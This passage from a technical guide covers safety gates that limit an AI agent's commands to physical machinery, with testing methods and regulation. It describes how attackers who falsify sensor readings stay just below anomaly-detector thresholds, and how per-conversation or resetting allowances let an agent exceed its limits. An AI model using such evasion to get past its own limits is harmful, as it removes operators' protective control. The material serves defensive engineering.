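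Another remedy is to limit the measured state, here the food's temperature, instead of the setpoint. This also catches drift that the agent didn't cause, such as warming from a failing compressor. But many processes keep changing after the gate acts. If the acid already in a water plant's pipes will lower the pH by another 0.8 after the dosing pump stops, a gate that has to keep the pH above 5 must stop the pump at 5.8. The engineer has to know the size of that further drop, and the plant can no longer use the range between 5 and 5.8.

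### Drift behind false readings

A limit on the measured state fails if the measurement is false. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) measures how far an attacker who falsifies readings or commands can push a process without setting off an alarm.

The alarms they studied use a model of the plant to predict each sensor reading from earlier readings and commands. The difference between the prediction and the actual reading is called the residual, r. The simplest test raises an alarm whenever a single residual exceeds a threshold τ. A running-sum test instead keeps a total S, which it updates with every reading:

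S_new = max(0, S + |r| − δ)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds its own threshold. The allowance δ is slightly larger than the usual residual, so S stays near zero in normal operation.

For example, suppose a tank's level sensor reports once a second, and the tank overflows if the reported level falls 30 centimetres behind the true one. If the single-reading test has a threshold of 1 centimetre, an attacker can add 1 centimetre of error every second and reach 30 centimetres in 30 seconds. With a running sum, a δ of 0.1 centimetres and a threshold of 2 centimetres, the attacker can add 2.1 centimetres at once but only 0.1 centimetres per second after that, so reaching 30 centimetres takes about 280 seconds.

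Urbina and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who always stays just below the threshold. Such an attacker is never caught, so a detection rate would be useless. They instead plotted the largest deviation the attacker could cause per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but lets the attacker do more damage.

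| System | What the attacker falsified | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acid dosing in a room-sized water-treatment plant | pH readings | Pushing the pH below 5, which damages the plant's membranes, took over 5 minutes against the best model and under 3 against two simpler ones |
| Tank in the same plant | Level readings | The running sum could prevent a spill with a false alarm about every 170 minutes; the single-reading test prevented one only with very frequent false alarms |
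| Recorded data from a US water utility with over 100 controllers | One signal | The running sum allowed smaller deviations, and a model that combined related signals reduced them further |
| Simulated power grid | Commands to the actuators | The attacker could hold the frequency away from 60 Hz, unless the controller summed its error over time |

In the last case, the controller summed its error over time and kept increasing its correction until the error was gone, so the frequency returned to 60 Hz. The temporary deviation could still be large, and Urbina and colleagues warn that a sudden error of more than 0.5 Hz can ruin equipment and that many such controllers running in parallel can make a grid unstable. This kind of control doesn't help against a false sensor reading, because the controller then steers towards the false value.

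The running-sum test is the better choice, but its false alarms are a serious problem. One every 170 minutes is eight or nine a day, and a plant monitoring 20 signals this way would have about 170 a day. Operators would soon ignore them. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) proposes changing the threshold at random from one period to the next, so that it's sometimes tight enough to limit a hidden attack. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) describes early warnings based on how likely a hidden attack is to succeed at that moment.

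These figures are upper bounds, because no real attacker knows as much as Urbina and colleagues assumed. In the grid simulation, the attacker even knew how much electricity people were about to use. A bigger problem with relying on such alarms to supervise an agent is that they detect only false readings and actuators that don't follow commands. If the agent in the cold store openly commands a warmer setpoint, the model predicts a warmer store, and the residual is zero. Only a cumulative limit or a limit on the measured state catches drift that the agent has permission to command.

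### Limits that reset

A cumulative limit is effective only if the rule for resetting it is sound. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was an automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX, built as conventional software with no learned component. Each time a sensor reading indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by a limited amount to push the nose down.

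According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second and by at most 2.5 degrees per activation, so it had both a slew limit and a limit on each movement. But if a pilot moved the stabiliser back with the electric trim switch, releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, regardless of its position.

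KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation of the first 737 MAX crash, explains that this design assumed pilots would undo the whole movement. If a pilot undid only a small part of it, MCAS still got its full allowance back. If the pilot briefly touched the switch after each activation, MCAS could move the stabiliser by 5.4 degrees in about 30 seconds, with 20 seconds of movement and two 5-second waits.

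Something close to this happened on Lion Air Flight 610 on 29 October 2018. The left sensor read 18 degrees and the right one −3, and MCAS used only one of them. In a little over five minutes it activated 21 times, and the crew trimmed the nose back up each time. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were mostly shorter. KNKT lists what followed. The trim scale is in degrees, and zero is full nose-down:

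| Seconds | Stabiliser movement | Trim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic nose-down, 8 s | 3.4 (from 5.4) |
| 8 | First officer nose-up, 1 s | 3.5 |
| 15 | MCAS nose-down, about 3 s, then first officer nose-up, 1 s | 2.9 |
| 19 | First officer nose-up, 4 s | 3.4 |
| 27 | MCAS nose-down, 8 s | 1.3 |
| 36 | First officer nose-up, 2 s | 1.3 |
| 43 | MCAS nose-down, 4 s | 0.3 |

The recording ended about ten seconds later. All 189 people on board died, and another 157 died when a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March.

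In its account of the Indonesian findings, AirlineRatings reports that Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as a less serious hazard. As a result, Boeing didn't test the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator or look at repeated false activations. An engineer reviewing a limit should therefore ask what happens if the agent uses its whole allowance, something resets the allowance, and the agent uses it again.

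Boeing's revised software lets MCAS activate once each time the measured angle of attack rises above the threshold. The pilot's switch now pauses MCAS without resetting the limit on how far it can move the stabilizer, so the total movement stays within 2.5 degrees. MCAS resets only after the measured angle has fallen well below the threshold. A faulty sensor signal that swung up and down could therefore reset it repeatedly, so Boeing also added a filter against such signals.

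#### What a second sensor costs

The new software also compares the two sensors' readings and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. On the Lion Air flight they differed by 21 degrees. The FAA says the threshold has to allow for manufacturing tolerances and uneven airflow around the fuselage. A tighter threshold would shut MCAS off unnecessarily more often, but the current one lets smaller errors through.

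With two sensors, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which one. Sassofia (2020), an aviation training company, says a disagreement therefore switches off MCAS and a related trim function for the rest of the flight. Losing MCAS is tolerable because it acts in conditions that airliners don't normally enter. A driverless car can't switch off its steering when two sensors disagree, so it needs a third sensor to show which is wrong or a backup controller that uses neither. Extra sensors also have to be independent, since two that ice up together will give the same wrong value.

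#### Resets in learned agents

Software agents give engineers many more ways to make the mistake of limiting each source of commands but not their combined total. If the gate keeps a separate allowance for each conversation with a language model, the agent gets a fresh allowance whenever somebody starts a new conversation. If two agents control the same setpoint and each may move it by 4 °C, together they can move it by 8 °C.

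The gate should keep one allowance for each actuator, no matter who sends the command, and store it in memory that survives a power cut. The agent may therefore use up the allowance on a Friday evening and be unable to adjust anything until somebody returns on Monday.

### Commands that are dangerous together

The 737 MAX's elevators, hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser, also control its pitch, and pilots move them by pulling on the control column. By the end, the first officer was pulling with a force of 93 pounds (42 kg), and the elevators still couldn't compensate for the stabiliser. The revised software limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that the elevators keep enough movement to control the aircraft. This is a joint limit, because how far one actuator may move depends on how much another can still correct.

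Water tanks show the same problem in a simpler form. Urbina and colleagues describe the level h of a tank with base area A by

A × (rate of change of h) = inflow − outflow

In their plant, the inlet valve closes when the water reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. Suppose the tank's base is 1.5 square metres, and the inlet and the outlet pump each move 1 litre per second. Opening the inlet and stopping the pump are each normal commands, but if an agent does both when the water is at 0.8 metres, the tank overflows after seven and a half minutes.

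If an operator needs ten minutes to react, the gate can enforce

(inflow − outflow) × 600 seconds ≤ A × (1.1 − h)

At full inflow with the pump stopped, 600 litres enter in ten minutes, so the gate can allow this combination only when the level is below 0.7 metres. Whenever the pump is off, the plant loses the use of the top 10 centimetres, or a third, of its working range of 0.5 to 0.8 metres.

The gate has to apply the rule to whichever command comes second. An agent could open the inlet safely while the pump is running, then stop the pump a minute later. A gate that always allows "stop" commands would leave the inlet open with the pump off. Blocking the stop could also be wrong, since the pump may be overheating. It's better for the gate to let the pump stop and close the inlet at the same time.

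Joint limits on several actuators require somebody to know which combinations are dangerous. Twenty actuators form 190 pairs, before counting groups of three or more. Nobody will analyse all of them, so it makes sense to write joint limits for the few combinations that can do harm quickly and to back them up with limits on the measured state. A limit on a tank's level works for any combination of valves and pumps that raises it, including ones nobody thought of, as long as the sensor is accurate and closing the inlet is enough to stop the rise.

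### When the timing is the hazard

A slew limit does not apply to a device that is either on or off, such as a circuit breaker. The command to close a breaker is the same whether or not the timing is right.

The best-known demonstration is the Aurora test at Idaho National Laboratory in 2007. A generator's voltage rises and falls in a regular cycle, which has to match the grid's cycle when a breaker connects the two. According to EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, the testers deliberately opened and closed the breaker several times when the cycles didn't match. The mechanical stress damaged the generator. Power Magazine points out that people can cause the same thing by accident.

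*A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro* (2022) describes events at a Canadian utility in December 2021, during routine work to put equipment into service. After one switching operation, a generator shut itself down. The crew found a wrongly configured governor (the device that regulates the generator's speed) and took it for the cause. They thought the breaker might have closed when the generator and the grid were slightly out of phase, but didn't consider that the two voltage cycles could have been exactly opposite, and they went on to the next test.

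The remedy is to let the agent only request a connection and have a synchronising relay, which compares the two voltages, close the breaker when they match. The wait for a match is sometimes longer than the agent's plan assumed. The BC Hydro case suggests that engineers should also check the relay against a separate measurement, because the crew in that case was using a synchronising relay.

Repeated switching can be harmful even if each command is acceptable on its own. Urbina and colleagues simulated hidden attacks on their plant's pumps rather than testing them on the real ones, because the rapid switching would have damaged the pumps.

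Refrigeration engineers have long protected compressors against this. Johnson Controls' *Anti short cycle delay* describes a minimum off-time that overrides any demand for cooling, so that the pressure in the system can equalise before the compressor restarts. Trane's *Symbio Compressor Minimum Runtime* gives a three-minute minimum for both running time and off-time in cooling-only units, though an emergency shutdown can cut the running time short.

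Trane's *Anti Recycle Timers CGAM* gives another rule, a token bucket that counts starts instead of messages. It allows a burst of two starts and one more every six minutes, so a compressor can start at most 12 times in an hour. If the compressor starts at minute zero and again at minute one, the third start has to wait until minute six. An engineer can put the same rule in the gate for any device that switching wears out. Like the allowance for a setpoint, the count has to survive a restart of the gate.

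These timers can prevent an agent from correcting a mistake immediately. If an agent mistakenly switches off the compressor cooling a server room, and the room warms by 1 °C a minute without cooling, it will be 3 °C warmer by the time a three-minute timer allows a restart. The engineer has to weigh that warming against the damage from restarting too soon, and may need a second compressor for rooms that would get too hot during the delay.

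## Testing the limits and stating what they guarantee

The limit on MCAS capped the movement from each activation but not the total movement in half a minute. An engineer can avoid such gaps by stating a limit's guarantee so that a single measurement could disprove it.

### Writing a claim

Suppose a gate controls the torque of one joint of a robot arm. The agent normally sends 50 commands per second. The gate lets the torque change by at most 1 newton-metre (N·m) per message and 6 N·m per 100 milliseconds. The claim could be:

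*In any 100 ms, the torque command that the gate sends to the motor drive changes by at most 6 N·m, whatever the agent sends, provided that the listed assumptions hold.*

"In any 100 ms" covers windows that start at any moment, so a gate that resets its count every 100 ms doesn't meet the claim. "That the gate sends" means that the limit is measured at the gate's output. "Whatever the agent sends" means that the claim still holds when the agent is replaced with a new version. By contrast, "the torque is limited to 60 N·m per second" could permit a single jump of 60 N·m every second.

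The safe reaction needs a separate claim. If the watchdog cuts the commanded torque from 30 N·m to zero at once, the first claim is false. The engineer can exempt the safe reaction from that claim and add another, for example that the gate commands zero torque within 80 ms of the last valid message.

The list of assumptions should cover at least these points:

- Every command to the drive passes through the gate. A service laptop on the same bus would break this assumption.
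- The gate's clock never jumps, and its error stays below a stated value. If the clock runs 1% fast, the guarantee covers 99 ms instead of 100.
- The sensors that the limits depend on are accurate to within a stated error.
- The gate runs the reviewed code with the reviewed limits, the agent can't change either, and each check finishes in time.
- The machine is in a state that the engineer analysed, with a stated maximum speed and load.
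- No more than a stated number of faults occur at once.

The claim that a change of 6 N·m in 100 ms is safe is separate from the claim about what the gate does. The safety claim depends on the time to harm and assumes that the drive carries out its commands. Keeping the two claims separate saves work later, because a heavier gripper changes the time to harm but not what the gate does, so only the safety claim has to be checked again.

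### Hostile commands and messages

Some tests try to exceed the claimed limits while all the assumptions hold. Others deliberately break an assumption to check whether the machine then reaches a safe state. In both cases, a separate recorder with its own clock should capture the gate's output, because a gate with a faulty clock also logs faulty times.

The tester starts with arbitrary and extreme commands: random bit patterns, values just inside and just outside each limit, and messages of the wrong length or in the wrong order. Random patterns quickly produce infinities and NaNs, which make up about one in 256 random 32-bit floating-point numbers. They aren't enough on their own, because if the permitted range ends at 40 N·m, a random generator would produce exactly 40 only about once in 4 billion tries. The gate fails if its output leaves the range, changes by more than 6 N·m in any 100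 ms, or stops. It also fails if it blocks ordinary commands, since a gate that blocked everything would satisfy the claim.

The tester next checks bursts that cross a window boundary by sending 12 messages 1 ms apart, each asking for 1 N·m more than the last. A correct gate lets the torque rise by 6 N·m and then holds it. A gate that resets its count every 100 ms lets all 12 through if the reset falls in the middle of the burst. The tester usually can't see when the reset happens, but can return the torque to its starting value and send a new burst every 1,001 ms. Each burst then starts 1 ms later in the gate's cycle, so 100 bursts cover the whole cycle in under two minutes. For hourly or daily limits, a test version of the gate with a simulated clock can run through a week in seconds.

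To test stopped and delayed messages, the tester unplugs the cable, freezes the agent's program without closing its connection, and holds messages back for half a second before delivering them all together. The gate fails if the arm keeps pushing after the watchdog should have expired, or if the gate carries out the old commands when they arrive. The watchdog must also expire when malformed messages replace valid ones.

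In a flooding test, the agent's computer sends messages as fast as it can while someone repeatedly presses the stop button. The test fails if a stop takes effect later than the calculated bound, or if the gate crashes. Some crashes take a long time to appear. For example, a gate that writes a 100-byte log entry for each of 3,700 rejected messages per second fills a 32-gigabyte memory card in about a day. The tester can start with a nearly full card to see sooner what happens when it fills.

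### Faulty clocks, sensors and power

To test for clock faults, the tester sets the calendar clock forward and back by an hour. The tester also starts the gate's microsecond counter a few seconds before it returns to zero, to avoid a 72-minute wait. The gate fails if its output jumps suddenly or it never accepts another command. The tester should also stop the clock. A watchdog that depends on that clock would then never expire, so it needs its own oscillator.

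Next, the tester falsifies sensor values by freezing a reading, shifting it, reversing its sign, replacing it with NaN, and feeding the same error to both sensors of a pair. The gate fails the test if a false reading loosens a limit without triggering an alarm or a safe reaction. Some errors will be too small for any check to detect. The tester should find the largest undetected error, and the engineer should state it in the claim and use it to recalculate the time to harm.

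The tester then cuts the gate's power for 10 ms, 100 ms and one second while the arm is moving, and separately restarts the agent. The gate fails if the joint jerks, if an allowance the agent had used up comes back, or if the arm starts moving again without the required permission. The simple gate in the earlier pseudocode would fail this test because its record of recent values is empty after a restart. If it restarts in 30 ms and the drive holds its last command meanwhile, a burst could raise the torque by 6 N·m before the restart and by another 6 N·m after it, all within 100 ms. The gate can prevent this by holding its output steady for the first 100 ms after it starts.

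### Measuring the whole chain under load

The last test measures the time from a physical event to the machine's physical response. The tester might move an object in front of the arm's proximity sensor and record the sensor signal and the motor current on the same oscilloscope. During the test, the agent's computer should run the largest model, every camera and all the logging for long enough to get hot. The chain from sensor to motor fails if any delay exceeds the value used in the time-to-harm calculation. It also fails if the delay grows from hour to hour, even if it is still within the limit when the test ends.

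Adding up the computing time measured separately for each part would miss the waiting between parts. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every 20 ms, the gate checks it every 10 ms and the drive accepts a command every 5 ms. Even if each part computes for less than a millisecond, a change can wait up to 35 ms in total.

#### The longest delay is usually rarer than the test is long

A test can miss the longest possible delay because the worst case often needs several rare events at once. Suppose a check normally takes 1 ms, and four independent disturbances, each occurring in one of every 100 cycles, can each add 2 ms. The check can take up to 9 ms, but all four disturbances coincide only once in 100 million cycles on average.

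At 100 cycles per second, a one-hour test covers 360,000 cycles. It has roughly a three-in-four chance of recording a time of at least 7 ms, but about a 0.4% chance of recording one of at least 9 ms. A machine running continuously would reach 9 ms about once every 12 days.

Disturbances can also be related, which makes short tests even less reliable. If two devices both work in 10 ms cycles but their clocks differ by ten parts per million, their relative timing shifts by 0.1 microseconds per cycle. Passing through every alignment takes almost 17 minutes, so a five-minute test covers less than a third of them. Adding a safety margin to the longest measured time helps, but the engineer can't determine from testing alone how large the margin has to be.

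### What 10,000 clean trials support

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. At 50 commands per second, a gate that failed 3 times in every 10,000 commands would fail about once every 67 seconds.

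Reliability is even harder to show by testing when a machine operates continuously. Performance level d, a common requirement for safety functions in robots, means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To support that by testing alone, one machine would have to run for 3 million hours, or more than 340 years, without a dangerous failure.

The bound also holds only for the conditions in the test. Trials in a cool laboratory don't cover operation in a hot cabinet, and 10,000 repetitions of the same command to a deterministic gate are closer to one trial than to 10,000. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. After repairing the fault, an engineer has to restart the count at zero, because the other 9,999 trials tested a different program.

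### openpilot's published tests

openpilot's gate is a good example of how to test safety code, because anyone can read both the code and the tests. The documentation for *opendbc* lists several checks that run automatically on the safety firmware:

- A program called cppcheck searches the code for common mistakes without running it. This is static analysis.
- An add-on checks the code against MISRA C:2012, a set of rules that bans or restricts error-prone features of the C language.
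- The compiler treats its warnings as errors, so code with a warning doesn't compile.
- Unit tests, which are small programs that each check one behaviour, cover the safety logic for every supported variant of car.
- The unit tests have to execute every line of the safety code.
- A mutation test checks the MISRA checks themselves. Mutation testing means introducing faults deliberately to see whether the tests notice them.

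According to comma.ai's *Safety* page, the company also tests each release in simulation, with the real hardware connected, and in a car. Ten devices in a company closet continuously replay recorded drives.

These checks are stricter than those in many research projects, but complete line coverage means only that each line ran at least once, not that it ran in every relevant situation. For example, a test with a single ordinary burst can run every line of a torque limit that resets every quarter-second without exposing the weakness at the reset.

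The documentation mentions mutation testing only for the MISRA rules. Anyone who builds a gate should also apply mutation testing to the limits, for example by changing a 6 to a 9 or deleting the window check. If every test still passes, no test was checking that limit.

### Tests, timing analysis and proof

Engineers can test the limits on the real machine, but only in the cases they try. They can cover every case with timing analysis and formal proof, which apply only to a model of the machine.

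| | Tests | Timing analysis | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Find faults in code, wiring and hardware | Bounds the time per check on a simple processor | Shows that the limit holds for every sequence of messages |
| Network | Show that the real switches drop excess traffic | Bounds the delay of a stop message if every competing flow has a limit | Shows that a schedule or protocol has no conflicts |
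| Agent | Estimate how often it succeeds or breaks a limit in the tested conditions | Bounds small, fixed networks on predictable hardware | Establishes some properties of small networks, but not that a large model's commands are right |

The 100 ms claim for the example gate has a short proof. Suppose the highest and lowest torque commands of the past 100 ms differ by at most 6 N·m. The window check keeps the new command within 6 N·m of both, so the highest and lowest still differ by at most 6 N·m once it is added. The gate starts with only one value, which makes the initial difference zero, so the limit holds after every message, however many the agent sends.

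This proof assumes exact arithmetic. Rounding can push a floating-point result slightly past the limit, so it's better to store torque as a whole number of thousandths of a newton-metre. The proof also assumes that the compiler, memory and clock work. It would still hold if someone had typed the limit as 60 instead of 6, but tests on the finished hardware can catch that kind of mistake.

A test can cover every possible input to a small enough function. If the last command and the new request are both 16-bit whole numbers, the step check has about 4.3 billion possible input pairs. A desktop computer that checks 10 million pairs per second can test them all in about seven minutes. The window check depends on a history of commands, and there are far too many possible histories to test, so it still needs the proof.

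### Binding rules for machinery in the EU

Several of these tests can serve as evidence that a manufacturer has met its legal duties under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the current Machinery Directive, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published in August by EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation. In January, industry groups used CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) to ask for a delay to those provisions, but manufacturers should plan for the January 2027 date.

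The Regulation's binding requirements include these:

- The manufacturer has to establish the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Losing or regaining power or a network connection must not create a hazard, and neither must a fluctuation in either.
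- Remote-controlled mobile machinery must stop automatically if it detects no validation signal "within a specified time".

The last requirement amounts to a watchdog, but the Regulation doesn't specify a timeout in seconds. The control-system requirements also set no general numerical limit on how fast a command may change or how many messages an agent may send. The manufacturer has to work out these values and justify them.

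The Regulation excludes motor vehicles, most aircraft products, and machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories. Cars have their own rules, some of which do set numerical limits, such as 3 m/s² for lateral acceleration in UN Regulation 79.

A learned safety function faces a stricter procedure than a conventional one. According to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an independent body has to certify any machinery that uses machine learning for a safety function. A simple gate without machine learning would probably avoid this requirement, even if the agent it limits is a large neural network. A trained switch like that of Miller and colleagues would probably trigger the requirement if the safety case relied on it.

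#### The gap until 2028

Under an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write them into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. A UK government memorandum in *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, explains which AI counts as high-risk. The machinery must be a type the Regulation lists for independent assessment, and the AI must either protect people or property, or be capable of endangering them if it fails. AI that only optimises performance doesn't count as high-risk.

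Critics object that manufacturers have no equivalent AI-specific duties in the meantime. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, so it never brakes and leaves no record of why. EUROGIP notes that the general safety requirements still apply in full. Both are right, but the lack of AI-specific duties matters much more for the forklift, where the AI is the safety function, than for an agent behind a conventional gate. With or without those duties, the gate must set limits, protect them from changes and survive a lost connection.

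### Advice and voluntary standards

In December 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published advice for operators of critical infrastructure together with its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI in the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, and it is explicitly voluntary. The agencies recommend that operators:

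- test an AI system on dedicated test equipment first, then on realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in production;
- check its effect on safety, including the delays it causes;
- set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation, and keep a way to return to manual control;
- limit active control by AI without a person involved.

The agencies also advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A conventional gate fits that advice because it makes the safety decision instead of the model. But letting an agent change setpoints all night with nobody watching goes further than the agencies recommend, even with a gate.

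The document's only figure for network use is a ceiling of 80% of bandwidth. It comes from a fictional example about collecting maintenance data from a generator, so it isn't a recommended cap for an agent's commands.

ISO 10218:2025, the two-part international safety standard for industrial robots, is also voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Unlike the CISA guidance, it sets some numerical limits. For example, a robot in manual reduced-speed mode may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second. The standard also covers how much force and pressure a robot may exert when it touches a person. These figures limit the robot's motion and contact, whatever software controls it, but they don't cover how many messages to allow or how fast a torque command may change.

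Standards for AI in safety functions are less mature. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, describes methods and risks. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. A gate falls in the last category.

TS 22440, a three-part technical specification with the same title, is still in development. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements to be used alongside existing safety standards. Part 2 will give guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* from the British standards body. Part 3 will contain examples, and the comment period for the ISO/IEC committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. An engineer can use the 2024 report for methods, but it contains no requirements, so a supplier's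 statement that a gate "complies" with it is not a guarantee.
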